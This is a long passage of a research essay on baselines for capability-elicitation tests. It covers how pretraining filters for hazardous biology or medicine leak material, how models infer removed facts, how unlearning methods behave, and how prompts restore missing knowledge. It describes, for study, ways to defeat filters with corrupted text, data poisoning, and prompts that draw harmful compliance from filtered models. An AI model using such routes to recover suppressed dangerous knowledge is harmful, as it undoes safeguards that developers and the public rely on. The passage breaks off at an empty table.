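Earlier experiments had shown that models can act on facts stated in their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts one in which a model was fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German, and answered in German when prompted to be Pangolin. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration that a model could do the harder task of inferring an unstated fact from many separate training examples. They wanted to know whether a model could piece together dangerous knowledge that a developer had censored, and they tested this with harmless subjects.

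In the best-known experiment, researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) random labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city, each giving the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances to keep the model from matching them to memorised figures.

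If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a very large circle. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. Identifying the city as Paris therefore requires combining several examples.

When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned the list of five cities but couldn't match them to their labels would score 20%. The fine-tuned models could also use what they had inferred. When asked about a typical food of the unnamed city, they gave the correct option a probability of 57% on average, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning.

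Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning, and it essentially failed at the city task. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models worked out the cities during training, since a model that struggles to combine examples in its prompt probably isn't combining remembered ones when it answers. However, they did not try to get the best performance from prompting or let the model reason step by step.

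Other tasks gave mixed results. Some GPT-3.5 models were trained on the outcomes of single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to distinguish the two with 90% confidence. Using the probabilities the models gave, researchers correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 models. Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition, even for an unusual one such as x + 883, but struggled with more complicated formulas. When two functions generated the data and neither had a label, the models performed poorly, though still better than the baseline.

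Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 probably couldn't do this in realistic, dangerous settings, where the hints would be sparser and buried in irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, so that judgement may not hold for today's much stronger models.

The experiment also differs from a filtering experiment because GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to existing knowledge. A model pretrained without any text about Paris might infer the unnamed city's coordinates from the same distances, but it wouldn't know the city's name or its local dishes. Hints can replace a missing fact only if the rest of the training data determines it. The functions are a better analogy for filtering in this respect, because a model can construct "add 883" from arithmetic without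 having seen that rule.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models almost completely failed at a task that looks easier. They invented people with names like ReverentDawn and trained a model on one person's birth year and the fact that a second person was born in the same year. Then they asked for the second person's birth year. Their main test model, Llama 2 13B, scored 5%, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. It scored only 6% when the two facts were next to each other in the training text, but 100% when both were in the prompt.

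Hu and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy on the training facts, so the model had generally learned what it needed. Training it on worked examples of the same inference made little difference. Teaching it to recall the relevant facts before answering helped when it had to look up two birth years and compare them, but not when it had to recall that two people were related. The model seems to have had difficulty retrieving the facts, since it could reason well enough once they were in its context.

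The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because models probably infer hidden facts best when hints are plentiful and lead to something they already know about. Thousands of examples pointed to the identity of each unnamed city, which was a famous place, whereas Hu and colleagues' question depended on a single link between two fictional people. Later work also fits this pattern, with many examples supporting one simple conclusion. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, some models fine-tuned to pick the riskier of two options could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources whose statements agree with other training data.

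A filtered model is therefore most likely to recover common, regular facts through hints. It might recover the month of the honey harvest, but probably not the result of one unusual experiment mentioned in a single deleted paper.

### Whether transfer is contamination

Researchers disagree, at least implicitly, about whether a never-learned baseline should include transferred ability. Rathi and Radford describe an ideal filter as one that removes exactly the text that improves the unwanted capability. Their own filter removes text that contains medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that other text may also improve medical ability. By their ideal, a better filter would have prevented the transfer. Shilov and colleagues instead want a model that behaves as if it had never seen the target data, and they don't expect any method to beat a perfect filter. Under that standard, the baseline includes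 whatever a model can work out from the remaining subjects.

The first standard suits a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release, because it matters little whether a dangerous ability came from a deleted subject or a permitted one. But it is hard to say how much such a filter should remove. Chemistry, arithmetic and the ability to read all improve a model's medical ability, and removing everything that helps would eventually leave only the untrained network, which cannot read the questions.

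For an elicitation test, there is a good case for leaving most transfer in, since the ideal baseline differs from the unfiltered model only in the target knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model scores 70% on a medical exam, a model trained without medicine scores 45%, and a model trained without medicine, biology or chemistry scores 35%. The earlier correction for guessing gives

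(0.70 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 45%

with the first baseline and

(0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 54%

with the second. The second figure also counts answers that the model could have reached through biology and chemistry alone.

Facts inferred during training are the difficult exception. If a filtered model has inferred the honey harvest from market notices, the fact is in its weights before the elicitation test begins. Fine-tuning that brings the fact out is elicitation, even though the model's training data included nothing on beekeeping. Using that model as a never-learned baseline would give the wrong verdict for that fact. Reasoning from general knowledge when answering causes less trouble, because the unfiltered model can do the same and there was no stored answer to bring out.

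Whether a correct answer counts as transfer or leakage also depends on how the experimenter defines the subject. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes human physiology, virology and immunology but leaves out public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and childcare. If a filtered model answers an exam question using something from an epidemiology article, that counts as transfer. It would count as leakage if the definition included epidemiology. A baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state precisely what the training data was supposed to exclude.

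Some abilities may not belong cleanly to one subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a method developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons to every layer of a model, one group for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology neurons, though the model can still use its general knowledge to make predictions about that text. Deleting those neurons gives a version of the model without the virology training.

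This is useful for studying transfer because both versions have the same general weights. Any virology ability left without the module must come from those weights, either through transfer from other subjects or from virology text that wasn't labelled as such. Anthropic tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data, with no loss of general performance. But these tests measured next-word prediction, so they don't show how much practical problem-solving ability survived.

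Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them cleanly. If an ability consists mostly of general skill, a filtered model may learn it from a few examples almost as fast as a suppressed model recovers it. An elicitation test would then have no usable cutoff for telling the two models apart.

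## Target material that gets past the filter

Real filters miss some documents on the target subject, and the model learns part of the target knowledge directly from them. This leakage is a more serious problem for a never-learned baseline than transfer, which would remain even if a filter caught every such document.

### From word list to removal

Pretraining collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so researchers filter them in automatic steps that take little compute. To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers on the target subject, collected for WMDP-Bio as examples of what to remove. They used Llama 3.3 70B to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of these papers, and then to reassess each term on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a sample that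 also included general biology papers were in papers on the target subject.

This produced the list of 6,178 terms that both the strong and the weak filter use. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks.

The weak filter's classifier is a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples. It reads a document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is target material. They chose a threshold of 0.0105, so a single chunk with a probability of just over 1% was enough to remove the whole document. They picked this value because it removed about 5% of the final training mixture. When they raised the threshold to 0.5 for another model, the filter removed only 2%.

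The classifier checks only the documents that the word list flags, so it can't catch any that the list misses, and it may wrongly release some that the list caught. If the word list flags 98% of the target documents and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the filter removes about 93% in total, and the share that gets through rises from 2% to about 7%. The benefit is that the classifier restores harmless documents that happen to contain two listed terms.

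This also limits what one can learn by comparing the filtered models with one another. All four combinations of strong and weak filtering used the same word list, so anything it missed was available to all four models. Their similar scores on the robust questions therefore don't show that missed documents hardly matter.

### How many documents remain

Recall is the share of target documents that a filter catches. The number it misses is

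missed documents = N × p × (1 − recall)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and p is the share of them that are on the target. The web collection had 409,935,485 documents, and the word list had a recall of 98.21% on the researchers' broadest test set. If 1% of the documents were on the target, the number left in the training data would be

409,935,485 × 0.01 × 0.0179 ≈ 73,000

That is three times the number of papers that O'Brien and colleagues started from, but probably less text. The average web document in the collection has about 1,200 tokens and the average paper about 6,200, so the missed documents would hold about 90 million tokens, or 60% as many as the papers.

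The 1% is an assumption, but other figures in the same paper make it plausible. The word list flagged 8.42% of the collection. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web documents, 11.4% of them as on the target. If that sample was representative, the target documents the word list caught make up 0.114 × 8.42%, or 0.96%, of the collection. The filter with the 0.5 threshold, which removes only material the classifier rates as more likely than not to be on the target, removed 0.94%.

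The recall figure is much less reliable, because O'Brien and colleagues measured it largely on scientific papers. Their first test set had 9,782 target documents, all WMDP papers or rewritten versions of them, and the word list caught 98.02%. When they added 1,027 target documents from the web, recall rose to 98.21%. Both percentages work out to 194 misses, so the word list missed none of the web documents. The researchers had taken those documents from ones the list had already flagged, so it could hardly have missed any, and its recall on web text is unknown.

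O'Brien and colleagues recognised that papers alone make a narrow test, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. These rewritten versions made up three quarters of the 9,782 documents. But they probably keep much of the original papers' vocabulary, which is what the word list matches.

A filter that requires two listed terms is especially likely to miss short documents. If a document contains λ listed terms on average and they occur independently, the chance that it has fewer than two is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing on the target uses a listed term once every 500 tokens. A 6,000-token paper would contain 12 on average, and the filter would miss it less than once in 10,000 times. A 500-token forum post would contain one on average, and the filter would miss it 74% of the time. It would miss posts that explain things in plain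 language even more often.

The number of missed documents depends heavily on the word list's true recall. The list caught about 3.9 million target documents by the estimate above. It would have missed another 437,000 if its recall were 90%, and about 1.7 million if it were 70%. At 70% recall, p would also be higher than 1%, since the estimate of p counts only documents that the word list flagged.

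Checking the filter's recall would be laborious but possible. If recall is 98.2%, about 73,000 target documents remain among the 375 million that passed, or one in 5,100. Labelling 75,000 of the passed documents, the same number that O'Brien and colleagues labelled among the flagged ones, should then turn up about 15 misses. If recall is 70%, it should turn up more than 330, which is enough to distinguish the two cases. The labels would have to be very accurate, though, because wrongly marking one harmless document in a thousand would produce about 75 false alarms, five times the number of real misses expected at 98.2% recall.

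### Why a few misses can matter

A filter that catches 98% or 99% of the target may still let through enough for a model to learn from. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training 64-million-parameter models on a collection of simple children's stories in English and a machine translation of them into Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled so that the filter would let them through. The models' prediction error on Spanish, called forget loss, dropped quickly once even a few stories got through.

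A small amount of text that gets past the filter can teach a model a lot, partly because the first examples teach the most. Suppose a filter is meant to remove Spanish, and the model's error falls by the same amount every time the quantity of Spanish text doubles. Going from 0.01% of the Spanish text to 1% takes about 6.6 doublings, as does going from 1% to all of it. A filter with 99% recall lets 1% through, so the model would still get half of the improvement between 0.01% and 100%.

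The absolute amount also matters. Shilov and colleagues had about 720 million tokens of Spanish, so 1% of it was roughly 7 million tokens of stories with a small vocabulary. A model can learn a good deal of elementary Spanish from that.

Selective Gradient Masking, which confines the target to a part of the network that is later deleted, was much less affected by missing labels than filtering was. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the resulting model had almost the same error on Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. The reserved part of the network was already handling the labelled Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too. The method left the model slightly worse at English than filtering did.

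Rathi and Radford found a similar sensitivity in medicine. They took the labels from their best classifier, which marks individual tokens as medical or not, and flipped a random fraction of them in both directions. They then pretrained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the damaged labels. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the fraction flipped is r, the error rate becomes

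error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term appears because flipping a wrong label makes it right. Their classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens, so it started with an 11% error rate. Flipping 5% of its labels raises this to 14.9%, and flipping half raises it to 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering significantly less effective when the rate was low, but further increases did less damage once it was high.

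Wrongly removing harmless text shouldn't help a model learn medicine, so the filtering was presumably weaker because the flips let medical tokens back in. Random flips scatter the leaked text evenly, so the model trains on a little of every medical topic. A real filter, such as a word list, tends to miss whole kinds of writing, such as patients' forum posts. At the same error rate, such a filter might leave one topic almost intact and remove nearly everything on another, and an average score for the whole subject would hide this.

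Rathi and Radford compensate for imperfect labels by filtering more aggressively. With a low enough threshold, even a poor classifier removes nearly all of the medical text. It also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn most other subjects from the harmless text that remains. In their experiments, stricter filtering gave a better combination of high medical error and low error elsewhere for large enough models, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

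This trade is reasonable for a developer who wants a safe model, but it doesn't give an experimenter a clean baseline. A filtered model with less leakage but weaker general ability still differs from the unfiltered model in more than the target knowledge.

Removing more text than the subject seems to require doesn't guarantee success either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens, although they defined only the top 5% as medical text. They still warn that any selection rule only estimates which documents teach the subject, so a model can keep learning it from the rest. They did not test how much the remaining documents contributed. To address the problem, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps and trained the model to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. This may make a model safer, but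 the model can't serve as a never-learned baseline, because it has been trained to do worse on medical text rather than only having that text withheld.

The evidence on how leakage changes with model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical documents out of the training data became more effective as their models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the gap was smaller at smaller sizes. But the unfiltered models also improved with size, so a filtered model can fall further behind them while still getting better at medicine.

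Rathi and Radford also worry that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might pick up an ability from the few samples that a filter misses. They call for experiments with models larger than 7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues share the concern and point to data-poisoning experiments, in which someone plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew.

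If leakage works the same way, filters have to improve as datasets grow. With ten times as many documents and the same p, recall would have to rise from 98.21% to 99.82% to keep the number of misses at 73,000. But the comparison with poisoning may be too pessimistic, because an attacker writes documents to teach one simple behaviour, whereas the documents that escape a filter contain assorted facts that nobody selected for teaching.

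There is also evidence that a model retains little from a few exposures. In one experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the pretraining data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model gained only about one percentage point on questions that had appeared four times, compared with 19 points on questions that had appeared 144 times. Most of what it learned from the rarer questions seems to have faded as training went on.

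I think these results fit together because some leaked material repeats itself much more than other material. Every Spanish story contains the same common words and grammar, so a small sample repeats the basics thousands of times. A specific laboratory finding may appear in only one paper that the filter missed. Leakage should therefore raise a baseline most on the common and regular parts of a subject. A model can also infer those parts most easily from neighbouring subjects, so it is hard to tell leakage from transfer using scores alone.

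### Fragments inside innocent documents

A filter that judges whole documents also lets through target material inside documents it is right to keep, and a count of missed documents doesn't include this material. GPT-2, for example, picked up French from snippets in English documents. In one example from Rathi and Radford, a speaker makes a remark in English, mentions that the French have a saying for it, and then gives the French sentence. A language filter would correctly classify that page as English and keep it, but enough such pages give a model a small set of French phrases to learn from, sometimes with translations.

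Medical text can also get past a document filter when it appears in an article about something else. One web page that Rathi and Radford labelled is about growing vegetables in water instead of soil, but it mentions in passing that fresh produce can carry bacteria that make people ill. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token article are about medicine, discarding it removes 49 harmless tokens for each medical one.

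Such fragments could easily contain more text on the target than the missed documents do. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of the 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* web collection contained a single 20-token sentence on the target. These sentences would total 410 million tokens, more than four times the 90 million estimated for the missed documents. Even a filter with 100% recall would leave nearly all of them in place, because recall is measured only on documents that are mainly about the target.

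Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the fragments that get past document filtering matter in practice. Removing medical documents cut the equivalent computation for their largest model to about a thirtieth, while replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder cut it to less than a seven-thousandth.

Part of that difference comes from the measurement. A model trained with placeholders gets almost no practice at producing medical words, so it will predict them badly even in sentences that require no medical knowledge. But it also answered fewer health questions correctly than the model trained without medical documents, which is harder to explain by lack of practice with the words alone. The model trained without medical documents probably did learn some medicine from the fragments in ordinary documents.

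### What counts as unseen

When the target is a particular passage instead of a whole subject, an experimenter can search for every copy, delete it, and retrain the model. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the retrained model is a clean baseline for that passage, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.

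The researchers gave each trained model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those 50-token sequences from the data and pretrained a new model from scratch. In stricter versions, they also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

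| What the filter deleted | Training data kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.38% | 8.0% |
| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.38% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.05% | 1.1% |

After exact removal, the new model still completed 40% of the sequences word for word. The strictest filter deleted almost a third of the training data and still left about 1%, or some 1,650 sequences, that the model could complete.

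Near-copies explain many of the cases where the model can still complete a sequence after exact copies are removed from its training data. One deleted sequence quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other pages quote the same amendment with a different comma, a missing phrase or another introduction. None of them matches the deleted sequence token for token, so the exact filter kept them all, and the model could learn the wording from any of them.

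Shorter overlaps have a similar effect. Many websites generate thousands of pages from one template, changing only a name or a title. Deleting the page for one surname leaves the pages for all the others, so the model only needs to copy the new name into a template it has already seen. Matching on shorter runs of tokens catches more of these pages, which is why the percentage falls steeply between the first row and the third.

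Most of what remains under the strictest filter is predictable from the prompt. Examples include multiplication tables, lists of consecutive dates and indexes that run through the alphabet. A model that continues "7, 8, 9" with "10" hasn't necessarily memorised the page. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the remaining sequences to the original GPT-2, which was trained on different data. The stricter the filter, the larger the share that GPT-2 could also complete.

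At least one sequence that passed the strictest filter, a numbered list of American presidents with their years in office, fits this explanation less well. The pattern predicts the numbering but not the names or dates. Those facts appear on many pages in other arrangements, and the model presumably assembled the list from them. This kind of completion is the most troubling for a baseline that is supposed to lack knowledge, because no search for matching text would have removed the facts.

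Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this experiment as one of the ten in their pretraining run. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having seen them in that form. The figure isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 40%, since the models and training data were different, but it confirms that the effect isn't limited to one setup.

Liu and colleagues also showed that models can learn a text from badly damaged copies. They chose recent texts that existing models could not plausibly have seen, such as a news excerpt, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. With about half the tokens replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case often worked too, because it changes the tokens without changing the words. Cutting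 a text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. Larger models were generally better at reconstructing the text. The researchers corrupted these texts deliberately to defeat a filter, but many texts on the web have similar accidental damage, such as transcripts with misspelled words and no punctuation.

Larger models also retain more of their training data. Trained on the same data, Liu and colleagues' smallest model memorised 76,648 sequences and their largest memorised 175,813. If the same text gets past the filter, a small model may therefore be a cleaner baseline than a large one.

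Liu and colleagues' retrained models could complete 40% of the passages, but they had learned most of that 40% from other copies. An experimenter who used one of these models as a baseline for memorisation would wrongly conclude that a model can complete 40% of the passages without having learned them.

Filters that match text by meaning instead of wording can remove material they should keep. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested this approach on training problems for reinforcement learning, aiming to delete any that duplicated a test question. The filter gave each pair of problems a similarity score and removed those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, reviewers judged 52 of 59 sampled removals to be mistakes, and at 0.85, 19 of 25. Raising the threshold usually lowered the error rate, but it rose from 20% at 0.95 to 25% at 0.98, and no setting met the target set in advance. Exact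 matching removed nothing from the same sample.

Some of those mistakes might be correct removals in a different experiment. For example, the reviewers counted a removal as false if the training problem was a changed version of the test question. That makes sense when checking whether a model has seen the answer. But a problem with different numbers can teach the same method, so an experimenter who wants a model that never learned the method would have to remove that problem too. The filter would need to catch every statement of a fact, in any wording, and every example from which a model could learn a skill.

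## When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering removes material only from a model's training data. Anyone who writes a prompt can supply the missing material, and the filtered model can usually use it. Picking up a fact or a task from a prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt.

Filtering out one subject does little to weaken this ability, because training on every other subject teaches it too. If a page about railways names a station twice, a model that has learned to look back at earlier text will predict the second mention better. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related skill with LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without following the whole passage. Their strongly filtered model guessed the last word correctly 47.29% of the time, and the unfiltered model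 47.08%.

A model has more trouble understanding a passage when a filter has removed the subject's vocabulary from its training data as well as the facts. When a question contained medical words, Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat them but almost always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. In some training runs, Rathi and Radford replaced medical words with a placeholder. In others, they left the words visible but didn't train the model to predict them. A model trained the second way can still learn something about what medical words mean, because they help it predict the ordinary words that follow. It would probably understand a medical passage better than a model that had seen only placeholders.

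### Passages, worked examples and search

When the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, the test measures reading rather than memory. Worked examples, which are sample questions with their answers, mainly show the model what kind of response the tester wants, though they may also teach a method. A model with a search tool has to find a useful passage first, and a filtered model may be bad at this if it doesn't know the subject's technical terms.

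Elicitation tests often use worked examples because these seem to give the model little new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 question-and-answer pairs from outside the test before each biology question. Even with these examples, the models suppressed by circuit breaking did worse than the filtered ones, and the unfiltered model did best.

The examples probably taught these models little about the exam format. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, with the target biology filtered out. Scores on the robust questions rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for the weakly filtered one, so both had evidently learned the format already. A model with less training on exam questions could gain much more from the same examples.

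Worked examples can also bring out leaked knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that researchers could draw out GPT-2's stray French through the prompt. When a filtered model improves after seeing examples, some of the improvement may come from the examples eliciting material that the filter missed.

If the target is a behavior, examples in the prompt may supply all of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from earlier research, one of them pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. Prompts filled with examples of compliance with harmful requests worked substantially better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that require no such knowledge. A baseline model trained without rude text, for example, could turn out ruder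 than the unfiltered model when the prompt contains a few rude replies.

### The same exam with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues built a separate exam to measure how much a passage helps. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, taken from the collection that had guided their filter. The closed-book version gave the tested model only the question and options, while the open-book version also included the abstract.

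The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts. When the prompt included them, it scored much higher, only slightly below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book version to a search tool that always finds the right page and never returns anything misleading.

The closed-book result is lower than the roughly 35% that filtered models scored on the robust WMDP-Bio questions. One possible reason is that the instructions to Claude were designed to prevent multiple-choice shortcuts. They specified the letter of the correct answer and asked Claude to avoid making that answer the longest.

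The small open-book gap is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may combine what a model remembers with what it reads. This is plausible because, although the paper describes the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, the instructions for writing them asked for questions that also required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The unfiltered model had more of that background, but it may also have been better at reading technical prose, and the exam can't separate the two effects.

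High open-book scores don't necessarily require much understanding either. If the correct option is the only one of the four that uses terms from the abstract, a model can pick it by matching words. The result shows that filtered models can find an answer in the supplied text, but it is weaker evidence that they can reason with unfamiliar biology.

### What perfect removal leaves behind

A year before this experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal would not stop a model from acting on the removed knowledge. They call it "ununlearning" when a prompt supplies knowledge that a developer removed from the model or that the model never had.

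Shumailov and colleagues give a toy example about animals. A model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger completely but has to keep "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which the model needs for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one line, and the model can reason about tigers again. This would work even if the model had never been trained on tigers, and no removal method can do better than that. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

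"UnUnlearning" offers an argument without experiments. The open-book test supports the simplest case, in which the prompt states the answer outright. The paper's tiger example is meant to show something stronger, that a short definition can unlock answers it doesn't contain. Once the model reads that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can work out that tigers have tails, but not that they live in Asia, because nothing it knows about cats or stripes implies that. Ununlearning from small hints should therefore work best for concepts built from familiar parts and worst for arbitrary facts, which a prompt has to state in full.

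Prompts that supply missing knowledge are a serious problem for a developer who wants a model to be incapable of something under any prompt. They matter less for a never-learned baseline, because the experimenter writes the prompts and can keep the target knowledge out of them. A baseline should be able to learn from a prompt, since the unfiltered model can, and losing that ability would add another difference between the two. A test is flawed if it supplies the target knowledge and the experimenter then counts the answers as evidence of what the model learned in training. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against prompts that supply the capability excludes the obvious cases, such as a dictionary in a translation test. The rule is harder to apply to a question that defines a technical term in its first sentence.

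### A language from one book

A model may never have learned a language even if nobody filtered its training data. Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials as a grammar covering the language's sounds, word forms and sentence structure, and 375 sentences in both languages. One version, of about 50,000 tokens, contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and a full bilingual word list. Another, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues considered most important for translation.

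This is a harder test than the biology exam because the book doesn't normally contain the translation the model has to produce. The model has to look up words, choose their forms and put them in order. It also has a lot of useful knowledge from training, since it can already write English and was probably trained on grammars of other languages.

The materials include chapters that explain rules, a word list that serves as a dictionary, and sentence pairs that serve as worked examples. A model that translated well with all three in its prompt might have learned Kalamang grammar, or it might have looked up each word and imitated the most similar example sentence. An experimenter would have to supply the parts separately to find out.

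*SIEVE* (2026) still uses the benchmark's 50,000-token version and sentence pairs to study how a model can learn from written instructions through changes to its weights, comparing the results with those of prompted models. The material was so long that the researchers had to extend their model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. They left out sample questions to keep the benchmark from leaking. If it leaks, newer models may have read the grammar in pretraining and would then no longer be examples of models that never learned the language. Each new model therefore needs to be tested again without the book.

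### Suppressed models that misread the passage

When the prompt includes a passage on the subject, a suppressed model often does worse than a model that never learned the subject, even though both have the same text and the suppressed model may also have some hidden knowledge to add.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They started with two chat models that had learned the answers in fine-tuning, then applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the material. They asked about the removed facts with and without a passage that stated the answer. Another language model marked each response right or wrong, and it agreed with a human marker on 97.5% of 120 sampled responses.

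On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, unlearning reduced performance by 15.5% to 100% when the passage was in the prompt, depending on the method. In one case the passage said that an author grew up in Karachi, and the model answered Tokyo. Other methods made the model produce nonsense. The damage also depended on the model. On Qwen3-8B, a method called UNDIAL left 97% of answers correct when the passage was present.

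Peng and colleagues trace the failures to how these methods work. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to lower the probability of the original answer, and the penalty carries over to prompts that contain that answer. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever the removed material comes up, and a passage containing the same names can trigger this. UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted answers instead of only penalising the old ones, which is gentler but removes less.

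These drops are relative to the same models before unlearning, so they do not directly compare suppressed models with never-learned ones. The biology exam partly provides that comparison. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models stopped answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. Neither version had learned the target from the filtered-out papers, so the suppression training must have damaged the models' ability to use the abstract. A model that had learned the biology before circuit breaking would probably fail in the same way.

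An open-book score can therefore rank the two models' knowledge in the wrong order. The model that never learned the subject gets the question right by using the answer in the prompt, while the suppressed model, which had once learned the answer, gets it wrong. Adding fine-tuning doesn't fix this problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their models resisted a combination of fine-tuning on the target biology and open-book questions, and when every model does well, the scores can't distinguish them.

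Real search results can contradict one another. Peng and colleagues also trained versions of their models to keep using supplied facts after unlearning. The RMU version answered 99% of questions correctly from a clean passage, but only 65% when they added one false statement and about 35% when they added five. Unlike a filtered model, an unfiltered model could use its memory to reject some false statements about a subject it had studied. A clean passage nearly closes the gap between the two models, but a search tool would probably widen it again.

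### Subtracting the score without help

The remedy is to test both models with and without the added material and report the difference:

gain = score with context − score without it

Suppose two models take the same exam three times. One has had its knowledge of the subject suppressed, and the other is a baseline that never learned it. They get no help the first time, worked examples that don't reveal any of the answers the second time, and passages that contain the answers the third time.

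| Model | No help | Worked examples | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Never-learned baseline | 35% | 43% | 85% |

With worked examples, the suppressed model gains 25 points and the baseline gains 8. The baseline's gain is an estimate of how much the examples help a model with little or nothing to elicit. The suppressed model's other 17 points probably come from elicitation. On a 1,000-question exam, sampling error in the difference between two gains is at most about 6 points either way at 95% confidence, so a 17-point difference would be a clear result.

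With passages in the prompt, the suppressed model gains 15 points and the baseline gains 50. The baseline, which has less knowledge, now gains more because more of the information in the passages was new to it. A tester who treated every large gain as elicitation would wrongly conclude that the baseline had knowledge it wasn't showing.

Prompts full of examples can accidentally mix the two effects. If some of the worked examples state facts that the exam asks about, the baseline's gain might rise from 8 points to 25, while the suppressed model, unable to use those facts, still gains 25. With the two gains equal, testers would miss the hidden knowledge. They need to check their examples against the exam questions for shared facts as well as shared wording.

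Plain gains also penalise a model that starts high, since it has fewer wrong answers left to correct. Dividing the gain by the share of questions that the model missed without help allows for this:

share of misses corrected = (score with − score without) / (1 − score without)

This assumes that the help doesn't turn right answers into wrong ones. The table applies it to Peng and colleagues' results on Gemma-2B-IT. "Adjusted" marks the versions trained to keep using supplied facts.

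| Method | Without passage | With passage | Gain (points) | Misses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
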